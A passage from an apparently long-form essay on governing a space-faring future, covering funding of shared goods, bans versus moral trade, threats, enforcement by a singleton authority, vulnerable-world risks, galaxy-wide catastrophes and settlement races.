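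The example assumes linear values for both private projects and the shared good. Forethought checked several other kinds of values and found that coordination never reduced spending on the shared good, but that spreading power more widely sometimes did.

Returns might instead diminish on both private spending and the shared good. Suppose there are 100 people, each with a utility of √x + 0.5√g, where x is that person's private spending and g is total spending on the shared good. Under Forethought's equations, a single owner would spend 20% of everything on the shared good. A hundred equal owners acting separately would spend only 0.25%, because each has much less money and therefore more pressing private wants. If they contributed together, they would spend 96%. A universalist who cared only about the shared good would therefore like a tax best, but would prefer a single owner to a hundred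 independent ones if nobody could collect a tax. This assumes that the single owner cares about the shared good as much as the others do, which is a large gamble when one person owns everything.

The hundred separate owners also illustrate a problem with small taxes. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, showed that when a government transfers a little money to the people whom donors already support, the donors reduce their gifts by the same amount, so the transfer has no net effect until private giving has fallen to zero. If the same holds for the hundred owners, a tax that raised less than the 0.25% they were already giving would not increase total contributions.

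Private wants can also have a fixed limit. Suppose each of 100 people needs one unit of resources to satisfy every private want and would happily spend the rest on the shared good. If there are 1,000 units in all, a single owner would spend 999 on the shared good, while 100 owners would spend 900 between them. Coordination would not change this if people value the shared good so little that even a matched contribution is worth less to them than their private wants. In a rich society, though, the single owner's advantage is small. With a million units, the totals would be 999,999 and 999,900, and nobody would need to be forced to contribute.

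Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared aims, however much that spending achieves. Forethought thinks this resembles how people behave now, since they rarely give away a larger part of their income after learning that charities do more good than they thought. Someone who always gives 2% would still give 2% if 10 billion others matched every dollar, so neither coordination nor the distribution of power would change the total spent on shared aims. A government could tax such people more heavily, but they would not vote for it, and it would be hard to argue that the tax made them better off.

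### Who shares the aim?

Even with linear values, people may prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a unit of private projects at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01, and a unit of the globally shared good at 0.0001. The nation has a billion people who think alike, and the world has 10 billion. A national agreement multiplies each contribution by a billion, so it is worth 10 million to the nationalist. A global agreement multiplies each contribution by 10 billion, but it is then worth only 1 million. The global agreement would be better only if the nationalist valued the global good more than a tenth as much as the national one. Weak universalist values may therefore justify a tax but not a global one.

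It is also uncertain how much people will agree on in the long run. Most people today value health, wealth and autonomy. But these are useful for many different goals, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what to do with them.

Some shared aims might be worthless or cruel. Forethought mentions harsh punishment of wrongdoers, and leaving large parts of space as nature preserves, which it would consider worthless. If people would otherwise have spent the money on harmless pleasures, a tax for such an aim would make things worse. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen often enough to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. A group mainly concerned with preventing cruelty has more reason to worry, because it would gain less from the good projects, and because people who can coordinate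 on a shared aim also give others something to threaten.

A compulsory tax also makes people pay for an aim they don't share. Christiano wasn't much troubled if the most selfish people lost a little, but he had in mind taxes of roughly 30% to 70%, whereas Forethought's example needs a tax of 99%. At that rate, the utility of someone who didn't care about the shared good at all would fall from 260 to 10. If a fifth of people were like this, the other 8 billion could fund the shared good by themselves and still have a utility of about 406 each. But exempting everyone who claimed not to care would give people who did care a reason to lie.

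The line of argument that began with Hochman and Rodgers depends on everyone gaining from the transfer. Pasour (1981) objected that real taxpayers never agree unanimously, so some people lose, and a standard that approves only of changes that harm nobody cannot recommend the tax. The tax can still be justified by weighing the gains against the losses, but that requires a judgement about how much each person's interests count.

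The existence of welfare states doesn't show that taxpayers share the aim either. Hochman and Rodgers later discussed the criticism that recipients of transfers can vote too, so the transfers may reflect recipients' political power rather than taxpayers' moral wishes. Friedman feared that a majority would come to tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and saw no solution except voters' self-restraint and goodwill.

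Goldstein and Salib, responding to Forethought in August 2026, argue that democratic leaders have their own reasons to fund public goods. They rely on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' behavior by how many supporters they need to stay in power. An autocrat who depends on a few people can buy their loyalty with private benefits, but a democratic leader needs so many supporters that it is cheaper to win them over with public goods. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change in the far future.

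We can test the idea with Forethought's example. A leader with W supporters has to spend W dollars to give each of them a dollar for private projects, which is worth 0.025 to each. Spending the same W dollars on the shared good is worth W × 5 × 10⁻¹² to each, so it pleases them more only if W is greater than 5 billion. A leader who needs a majority of 10 billion voters just meets this condition, while one who needs a thousand generals falls far short. But the leader with a bare majority would also have reason to take everything from the other voters, including their basics, which is an extreme form of what Friedman feared. Selectorate theory is also mainly about things voters use themselves, such as roads and education. Leaders may find that these win votes more effectively than flourishing civilisations in distant galaxies.

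Goldstein and Salib imagine the far future as a federation with many levels of government, where the levels that cover more territory impose weaker requirements. This would suit the nationalist, who wants to pay mostly for national projects. It would not be enough in Forethought's main example, where the shared good gets nothing unless more than 5 billion people contribute. There, the widest level of government would have to collect nearly all the tax.

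## Is it better to ban conduct elsewhere or to bargain over it?

In Forethought's main example, everyone wanted the shared good, and the difficulty was getting them all to contribute. A group that objects to what others do at home has a different problem, because the others want to continue. It can seek a ban or offer the others something in return for stopping.

Bargaining instead of banning shifts the burden from the people who have to change to the people who object. In the opening case, the group owns a tenth of settled space and others use the rest cruelly, so its total is −0.8. Suppose the others have linear values too, and humane methods would give them 1% less of what they want. The group could compensate all of them by handing over about 9% of what it owns, which would raise its total to about 0.09, compared with 0.1 under an effective ban. But if humane methods gave the others 20%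 less, cruelty would continue in half of settled space even if the group handed over everything it owned. On these assumptions, a group can end all the cruelty by bargaining only if the fraction that others would lose by stopping is no larger than the group's share.

### Harm and disapproval

Whether the group should have to pay depends partly on why it objects. The conduct may harm beings in the other region who never agreed to it and can't leave, or it may harm nobody and the group may disapprove of it anyway, as followers of one religion may disapprove of another's worship. Either objection makes b low in the formula, because the formula measures only how much the group minds the conduct, regardless of its reason.

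If the conduct harms nobody, everyone with a stake in it can bargain. If outsiders won't pay enough to stop it, that is some evidence that it matters more to the people doing it, at least if the two sides are about equally rich. If the conduct has victims, they have the most to lose but may have nothing to offer, as with a caged animal. The amount offered to stop it then depends on how many outsiders happen to care and how much they own. A ban is therefore much easier to justify when conduct has victims than when outsiders merely disapprove of it. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that society may use force against someone only to prevent harm to others.

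But people disagree about what counts as harm and who can suffer it. Forethought gives the example of digital minds designed to genuinely enjoy their servitude and never complain. It thinks their servitude might still be bad. They would consent if asked, but their makers would have determined that answer in advance. A rule against harm therefore needs an agreed list of who can be harmed and how, and groups with different values would have to bargain over that list.

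### The case from future suffering

Writers who prioritize preventing suffering have made the most detailed case about distant victims. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several ways settling space could multiply suffering without anyone intending it. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life, including vast numbers of animals that die painfully soon after birth. Some learning algorithms inside huge computer systems might also be capable of suffering, and their owners might keep using them because they were useful.

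Tomasik estimated a roughly 70% chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. The estimate leaves out happiness and any deals between groups. His main reason was that life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured much more could run enormously more minds. Unless very few of those minds suffered, total suffering would probably rise, even if the settlers rescued every suffering animal they found.

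The fraction could be very small and still matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. It gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in 10 billion would be unhappy, but the unhappy beings would outnumber the people alive today by about a million billion to one.

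All this might seem to justify a ban on settling space, but aliens might settle the region instead and be crueller. Tomasik tested this objection with a simple calculation. He supposed that humane settlers would cause 0.5 units of suffering and aliens one unit, and that there was an even chance that humane values would lose control of human settlement, making it as bad as the aliens'. Human settlement would then cause 0.75 units on average, so it would be better than staying at home only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come was above 75%. Tomasik found it hard to believe that the chance was that high.

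He still opposed fighting for a ban. He expected that someone would keep developing the technology unless stopped by extreme measures, and that those who continued would eventually hold most of the world's power. He preferred to let them spread into space if they gave more weight to preventing suffering. This compromise offered a better chance of getting an appreciable part of what he wanted, instead of a tiny chance of getting all of it. It would also look better if settlement turned out to reduce suffering, which he thought 30% likely. He also worried that confrontation would make people who try to reduce suffering despised, when nearly everyone already cares about preventing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk also recommends compromise with people who want humanity to have a future in space.

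These arguments mostly concern what a small minority can achieve, and they would be much weaker for a group that could easily win a ban. They also don't count against narrower rules, which can result from a bargain. In another of Tomasik's examples, a company trains robots with an effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners ask the legislature to ban it. After a long fight, the two sides agree on an enforced rule that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This gives the campaigners most of what they wanted.

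### Two readers and one book

Where conduct has no victims, a ban conflicts with people's freedom to run their own lives. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that even a very weak guarantee of private liberty can also conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer. Sen thought each person should decide private matters, such as the colour of their walls and whether they sleep on their back or their belly, even if a "nosey" majority minded.

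The second half of the conflict is the Pareto principle, which sounds almost impossible to reject. The legal scholar Howard Chang describes it in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) as the idea that if each person prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the first.

Sen's best-known example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to.

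| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude prefers that nobody read it, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Lewd prefers to read it himself, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Together, these rankings give Lewd the book. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" must rank above "Lewd reads it". The rankings form a circle, as Econlib notes in its account of the example, so society has no best option.

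Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the conflict arises only when people have what Christiano called meddling preferences, which are preferences about one another's private choices. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and neither would want to change anything. Universalist values that include disapproval can therefore leave everyone with an outcome they would all trade for another, even when every group controls its own region.

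The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1974) suggested that people should be able to bargain away their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would be better off by their own standards. In Gibbard's own example, two neighbours hate each other. One loves blue and hates red, and the other loves green and hates yellow. Without a contract, they paint their houses blue and green. But each would put up with a hated colour to inflict one on the other, so they both prefer a contract that makes the first house red and the second yellow.

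Once they have signed, each neighbour would gain by repainting in the colour he loves, whatever the other does, so somebody may have to enforce the contract. Holbo (2009), in *Lewd and Prude*, thought that the bargain was foolish but perfectly compatible with liberalism, since everyone had freely chosen to make it. A commenter who defended Sen pointed out that if Lewd picked up the book a week later, the state would have to fine him, and imprison him if he refused to pay. On this view, a liberal state shouldn't enforce every freely made contract. Holbo replied that a state can refuse to enforce the worst contracts, such as selling oneself into slavery, and still enforce some silly ones.

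Enforcement would be more intrusive for the book than for the houses. Anyone can see the colour of a house from the street, but checking that Prude has read every page and that Lewd has read none requires watching them at home. An informal promise between friends avoids such monitoring, but Prude and Lewd would have to trust each other.

Some solutions don't use contracts. Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. He also suggested that someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle. A reply in the spirit of Mill applies the Pareto principle only to the choice of a general code of rights and to what people do within that code, so nobody can invoke the principle against a particular right. In *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007), the economist Kaushik Basu took up the related question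 of when a state may override a voluntary contract, and looked for general rules that rely only on what makes people better off.

Another possible answer is to add up how strongly people feel on each side and let the larger total win. This may protect private choices in a village, but it works badly for a whole world. Suppose a woman cares about choosing her own books with a strength of 1,000, and 10 billion strangers each mind her choice with a strength of one millionth. Their disapproval adds up to 10,000, so she loses. A global authority that enforced meddling preferences this way could overrule almost any private choice that most people found slightly distasteful.

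Sen's guarantee covers a person's private choices, such as the color of their own walls or the position they sleep in. What someone does to a captive is not private in that sense, so none of this protects cruelty. A group that objects to both cruelty and strange customs therefore has reason to ask for a ban on cruelty and, at most, to bargain over the customs.

### How moral trade works

*Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), examines what such offers could achieve. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't find it hard to give up meat, so he agrees to do so if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. By Victoria's standards,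 she has roughly doubled the good she does for animals. By Paul's standards, his small sacrifice gets the poor several hundred dollars a year.

People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the gifts would cancel out, they both prefer to give the money to Oxfam. The deal can work even if each believes their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Each then thinks the two campaign gifts together do as much good as $500 for their own side. The trade would send $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so they should make it if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

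Ord identified two kinds of trust that these deals require. The first is factual, since Victoria has to know that Paul isn't eating meat. Friends can ask each other, and strangers can leave deposits with a third party and lose them if they cheat. The second is counterfactual, since she also has to know that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Contract law can't help with this, and even Paul may not know.

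Moral trade can also encourage the conduct that people are paying to stop. In Forethought's example, someone buys a caged bird to set it free, but the dealer may use the money to catch another one. Ord accepted that someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He thought this would reduce the benefits of moral trade but not outweigh them, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did harm overall. That may be too optimistic when there are many buyers, because each can see the bird she has freed but may not notice the extra trapping, which is spread over the whole market.

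Many people dislike putting a price on moral matters. Tomasik cites research on "sacred values" which suggests that offers of money can make people less willing to compromise on them, though people are more willing to give up one sacred value for another. Pelc (2025) studied attitudes to moral trade and concluded that such trade holds promise for polarised societies, even on morally fraught issues. He found that people's style of moral reasoning and their religiosity affected their attitudes, and that the design of the exchange matters.

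### When there is much to gain

Bargaining is most promising when the two sides want different things. Forethought notes that some groups may want habitable planets or nearby stars while others don't mind what they get or where it is. Some may want resources soon and others may be happy to wait. A concession can also require very little sacrifice from one side. If most people care little about digital minds but could easily treat them well, a minority that cares a great deal could secure much better treatment for them by offering something in return.

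The sides can also find a use of resources that satisfies both. Tomasik imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Each side has an even chance of winning everything, worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about insect numbers. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some copies of everything else. If this compromise is worth 60 to each side, both should accept it, since fighting is worth only 50.

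The same deal would fail if the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning. They could expect 80 from a fight, so they would want more than that from a compromise. As Tomasik acknowledged, bargains give more to those with more power, whatever we think is fair. This matters most for the first kind of objection, since victims usually have no power.

Two groups with linear values gain much less from trade if they want to use the same resources in different ways. Suppose each group owns half of everything, and values a unit of resources at 1 in its own preferred use and 0 in the other's. A mixed use worth h to both would help only if h were above 0.5. A society that is both blissful and wise might be worth 0.9 both to people who want bliss and to people who want wisdom. But if each group wants a very specific kind of mind, a mixture may be worth almost nothing to either, and they can do no better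 than keep their halves. Forethought suggests that groups with similar views may even gain less from trade than groups with very different ones. Two groups that worship different gods can't combine their services, but either could easily strike a deal with someone who mostly cares about the environment.

Trade may also become harder as people grow richer and spend a larger share of their money on linear wants. A universalist who hopes to buy a large part of the universe from people with modest needs would do better to agree on terms before those people become very rich.

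### Threats

Caring about what happens in every region also gives others something to threaten, as Bob's concern for animals did for Alice. Even a small rival could make such a threat without leaving its own territory. Suppose that a group owns a tenth of everything and considers others' regions neither good nor bad, so the total value by its standards is 0.1. A rival that owns a hundredth of everything threatens to fill its own region with suffering, and the group considers each unit of that suffering 20 times as bad as a unit of its own projects is good. If the rival carried out the threat, the total would fall to −0.1. By its own standards, the group would do better to hand over everything it owned, which would leave the total at 0.

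An offer to trade need not make the world worse in either side's view, but a threat leaves its target worse off than if the other side had never existed, whether the target gives in or refuses. Forethought adds that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried one out. If bad things count much more than good ones, carrying out just a few threats could also destroy most of the future's value. Forethought says it hasn't studied the subject in depth and that little has been published about it, partly because people worry that discussing threats could encourage them.

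A universalist could resolve never to give in to threats. If everyone believed this, threats would be pointless, but one rival who doubted it or wanted to make an example of someone could still do great harm. A globally enforced law against threats would be safer. Forethought doubts whether every group would agree to a system that reliably prevented threats, and whether such a system would be stable.

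There are fairly clear reasons for this doubt. Groups that are good at making threats and hard to threaten would lose from the law, and might demand payment before accepting it, which would itself be a kind of extortion. A court would also have trouble telling threats from trades. Someone who has always farmed cruelly and asks for money to stop is offering a trade, while someone who started in order to be paid is making a threat. The court would have to know what each would have done if payment had not been possible, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again. A ban on the cruelty itself would avoid this question because it would apply to both farmers. So even someone who generally prefers bargaining has a reason to support bans on the worst conduct, because such bans take away the most effective threats.

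Bans create risks for minorities too. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Will MacAskill points out that a majority could prohibit something it values little but a minority values highly. He compares this to present laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who cared only about pleasure might see as a ban on the best things money can buy. A group with a tenth of the world's resources should expect others to write most of the bans, so it has a reason to want few of them.

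### How much enforcement do deals need?

Many bargains need no central authority. If Victoria and Paul check on each other once a year, either can stop when the other does, and the prospect of future benefits gives both a reason to keep the bargain. Tomasik cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played repeated games where each could gain in the short run by cheating. The successful programs cooperated at first and punished cheating, without outside enforcement. Deposits can protect shorter deals if both sides trust whoever holds the money.

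These methods work poorly for a single, permanent division of space. A group that has already received its galaxies has little reason to keep its promises about how it will treat the minds in them. Distance also makes checking slow. Tomasik imagined a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Messages between the congress and its most distant members would take 55 million years each way. He therefore saw a case for reaching compromises before people spread out.

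Forethought thinks superintelligent AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. If each group sent out settlers or machines that could only act within the terms of the deal, and the others could verify this beforehand, no police force would have to follow them. But someone would still have to deal with groups that never signed.

Whether an enforcer counts as a singleton in Bostrom's sense depends on what it could do if the strongest party resisted. An office that holds deposits is not a singleton, because a powerful group could ignore it and lose only the money. A court that relies on its members to carry out its judgments is not one either, unless they act together so reliably that they amount to a single agency. A body that could stop any group from carrying out a threat anywhere would be very close to one. It would have to be stronger than any likely coalition and able to inspect every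 region, since suffering can take place inside a computer. It would also need an income and the power to settle territorial claims. With all these powers, it would probably meet Bostrom's definition even if its charter covered only contracts and threats.

If a group objects only to harm, its aim requires much less power than this. But a weaker body might fail against the groups most willing to make threats.

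### Merging by agreement

Groups could also create a single authority by agreement. Christiano suggested that agents whose values are easy to state might pursue an explicit compromise between those values. They would hand their resources to a common agent and instruct it to pursue the combined goal, instead of signing a contract and watching each other. Neither side would keep forces it could use to break the deal later. This would solve the problem Powell described, in which a side whose power is growing can't commit to today's bargain.

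Whether both groups would agree to merge depends heavily on the details of the combined goal. Suppose that two groups have linear values, that each unit of resources can serve either value equally well but not both, and that the common agent maximises a weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The agent would spend everything on the value with the larger weight. The other group would refuse to merge unless the agreement reserved a share for it or gave it a fair chance in a lottery.

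Merging could put outsiders under pressure to do the same. Christiano considered a case in which AIs with 1% of all resources form a very efficient coalition, and the humans who hold the rest can't form 99 others like it because they don't yet know exactly what they want. He thought the humans had reasonable alternatives. They could divide the proceeds of joint projects fairly, or give members a vote to overrule certain uses of common resources. They could also set resources aside for a later lottery, and use the time before the draw to become wiser and bargain over how the winner would use them. These arrangements work better among people who already trust one another or want similar things.

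If every group eventually joined, the result would be a singleton that all its founders had accepted, though perhaps reluctantly. As Forethought notes, the outcome of any bargain depends on the balance of power and on what would happen without an agreement, so a group that could make credible threats before the merger would probably get better terms. Beings with no resources to contribute would have no part in the negotiations, and the new authority would protect them only if one of the founders had given something up to include them.

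## Which dangers could only a common authority remove?

A body strong enough to stop threats everywhere could also protect people from other dangers that no group can remove alone. Bostrom gave four examples in his 2005 list of a singleton's advantages. A singleton could prevent arms races, as well as a race to settle space in which the settlers burned up the resources they wanted. If it existed when one state or person gained a sudden technological lead, it could stop that state or person from harming everyone else or taking most of the world's resources. It could also change the conditions of competition so that evolution did not push people and machines towards a terrible future.

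Such dangers can give universalists and non-universalists alike good reason to want an authority, because someone who cares only about their own region doesn't want to lose it either.

### Catastrophes that one person could cause

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, many people could have destroyed a city.

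Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve coordination problems that involve vital security interests. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

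Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million may be willing to commit mass destruction and impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. Persuading half of them not to attack might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons would need thousands of users to devastate civilisation and others only one, so the remaining half could often still be enough. His general solution is policing that can catch people while they are still preparing an attack, combined with a global institution that can make every state carry it out. If one release of an engineered disease could kill billions, a single state that refused would leave everyone exposed.

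Some of these dangers can be addressed without a common authority. If every state is willing to police its own territory, no global institution has to force them to do so. Bostrom also recommends partial measures, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

A common authority might not help if the danger comes from a mistake. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood one of the bomb's ingredients. A world government that relied on an equally bad calculation could approve an experiment that destroyed everyone.

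Where enforcement would work, the case for it doesn't depend on universalist values. Bostrom notes that even people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. This argument supports only narrow powers, because the institution would have to prevent the worst catastrophes but wouldn't need to make states cooperate on anything else.

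### From one planet to a galaxy

Settling other planets would limit the harm from an asteroid, which would hit only one of them, but it might not reduce the need for a common authority. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) argues that some catastrophes could spread from one star system to all the others. If so, more settlements would mean more places where such a catastrophe could begin.

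Suppose that 10,000 settlements govern themselves, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting a catastrophe that destroys them all. If the risks are independent and constant, the chance of catastrophe in a given century is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. Over 100 centuries, it rises to about 63%. With only one settlement, the chance over the same period would be about 0.01%.

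Toby Ord, in a comment on Stone's post, added the benefit of backup planets. In his model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail. With one planet, the risk of losing everything is about 10% per century, and with two it is about 1%. The risk is lowest, at roughly seven in a million, with about six planets. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63% per century. Ord called the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but it illustrates how settlement could first reduce the total risk and then increase it.

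An authority could greatly reduce the risk even if its control were incomplete. If it made each of the 10,000 settlements in the example a thousand times safer, the chance of catastrophe over 100 centuries would fall from 63% to 0.1%. If it missed one settlement in a hundred, the chance would still be only about 1%. Over a million years, though, the missed settlements alone would bring the chance back to 63%.

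Stone wants civilisation to last for billions of years, so he asks for much more. Its government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every route to a catastrophe, observe any activity that might lead to one and have the power to stop it. Stone remarks that these last requirements basically describe God, and would ban interstellar travel until people have solved the problem.

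Ord suggested less demanding options. Most settlements could have no people, or their people could live with simple technology or in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. He also noted that lasting survival requires the risk of catastrophe to keep falling. A constant risk of 1% per century eventually makes catastrophe almost certain, but if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving forever is about 90%.

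### Are such catastrophes possible?

Stone's argument depends on whether anyone could cause a catastrophe that spreads without limit. The clearest candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if a small region changed to a more stable one, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. Another candidate is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact.

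Lukas Finnveden replied to Stone's list item by item. The percentages below are Stone's guesses about whether each danger is possible and, if it happened, whether it would end a civilisation that filled the galaxy.

| Danger | Possible? | Would end a galactic civilisation? | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | An advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy them in time |
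| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | No firm view |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | It may be possible in principle without anyone being able to cause it |
| Particle decay, altered physics, contact with other universes | 10% each | 100% each | No firm view |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | The second figure seems high |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | A serious concern, but a very broad one that need not spread everywhere from one place |
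| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | Depends on attack being stronger than defence, which is probably false |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | The same |

Stone partly based the 50% for vacuum decay on a survey. Finnveden noted that the figure was for whether vacuum decay could happen at all, and that respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole with a mass of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

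Finnveden also expected people to find solutions before they settled many stars, perhaps by sending AI monitors with the settlers. Even Stone, when asked, put the chance that interstellar travel would doom the future at just over 50%.

Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, suspected that Stone had treated the risks as more independent than they are. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, no number of settlements can cause it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is impossible, and that the earlier figures hold if it is possible. The risk over 100 centuries is then about 32% instead of 63%, and it never rises above 50%, however long civilisation lasts. If the 100 centuries pass safely, the chance that vacuum decay is possible falls from 50% to about 27%. Long survival would therefore be some evidence that the authority was unnecessary, but people could get that evidence only by taking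 the risk.

### Who would take precautions without being forced?

In the original example, one settlement that made itself perfectly safe would hardly change the total risk. A settlement that cared only about its own region would give up at most about a ten-thousandth of what it had to make itself safe, but it would give up as much as 63% for a rule that made all 10,000 settlements safe. Such settlements therefore have a strong reason to want enforcement, because none of them would do much without it.

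A universalist settlement would do far more on its own to avoid endangering others. If it valued each unit of resources in other regions a fifth as much as a unit of its own, it would give up about a fifth of its region's value to make itself safe for the others. It would still want the rule, since it could not protect anyone from the other 9,999 settlements, but it would need less pressure to comply.

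Some universalists might instead cause the catastrophe themselves. According to Stone, their most likely motive is a wish to end suffering throughout a galaxy. The group in the opening case values all of settled space at −0.8, so it would consider destroying everything, which it values at 0, an improvement. Such a group has no reason to support a rule that protects the galaxy as it is, unless the authority enforcing that rule also stops the cruelty. Stone's requirements for a galactic government do include preventing suffering on an astronomical scale.

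### Races that all sides would like to stop

Arms races can make everyone worse off without anyone wanting destruction. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed. Each side might then attack because it feared the other was about to. A global institution could order both sides to dismantle their weapons and could send inspectors to check, or it could keep some weapons itself in case anyone cheated.

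Space settlement could lead to a similar race. In his list of advantages, Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which predicts that without a singleton, competing settlers would burn up the resources of space. As Carlsmith describes it, each side wastes resources to travel as fast as possible, though all would prefer to go more slowly.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the sides' values affect this. Two groups can divide 100 units of resources. If both hold back, each gets 50. If both race, racing uses up 40 units and each gets 30. If only one races, it uses up 20 units and gets 60, while the other gets 20. The table shows the total value of each outcome to one group, where v is again the value it places on each unit the other group has.

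| | Both hold back | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial, v = 0 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Universalist, v = 0.5 | 75 | 45 | 70 | 50 |
| Universalist, v = −1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | −40 |

A parochial group does better by racing whatever the other side does, so two such groups will race and get 30 each, when an agreement they could trust would give them 50 each. Universalists who approve of each other's plans, with v at 0.5, do better by holding back whatever the other does, so they need no enforcer. If they detest each other's plans, with v at −1, an agreement gains them nothing, because each is as pleased by the other's losses as it is upset by its own. A group with v between 0 and one third has the same incentives as a parochial one.

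Universal concern can therefore make a truce unnecessary or unwanted. People who care little about what the other side does with its resources have the clearest reason to want an enforced truce.

A common authority may also not be the only way to stop such a race. Carlsmith is optimistic that the sides could coordinate, since none wants to waste resources and better technology may help them make credible promises. Bostrom is more doubtful because of the Cold War. The superpowers' arsenals grew to 70,000 warheads by 1986, and decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most of the warheads could have reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them, partly thanks to treaties that no world government enforced.

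Agreements may be hardest when a very small private gain can tempt people. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. The superpowers could at least negotiate with each other, but billions of individuals would need governments to act for them.

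A race may also end with one side so far ahead that it can take everything, which is the extreme inequality on Bostrom's list. Anyone who expects to lose has a reason to want an authority in place beforehand, whether they care about everyone or only about themselves.

### Values that win by consuming

Agreements can stop a race only if all sides dislike the waste. Groups with the "locust-like" values that Carlsmith described don't mind it, and might burn a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Carlsmith's utilitarian and paperclip-making machine could agree to go slowly, because each has a use for the galaxy, but the locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement. They might also enjoy building weapons for their own sake, in which case nobody could negotiate an end to an arms race with them.

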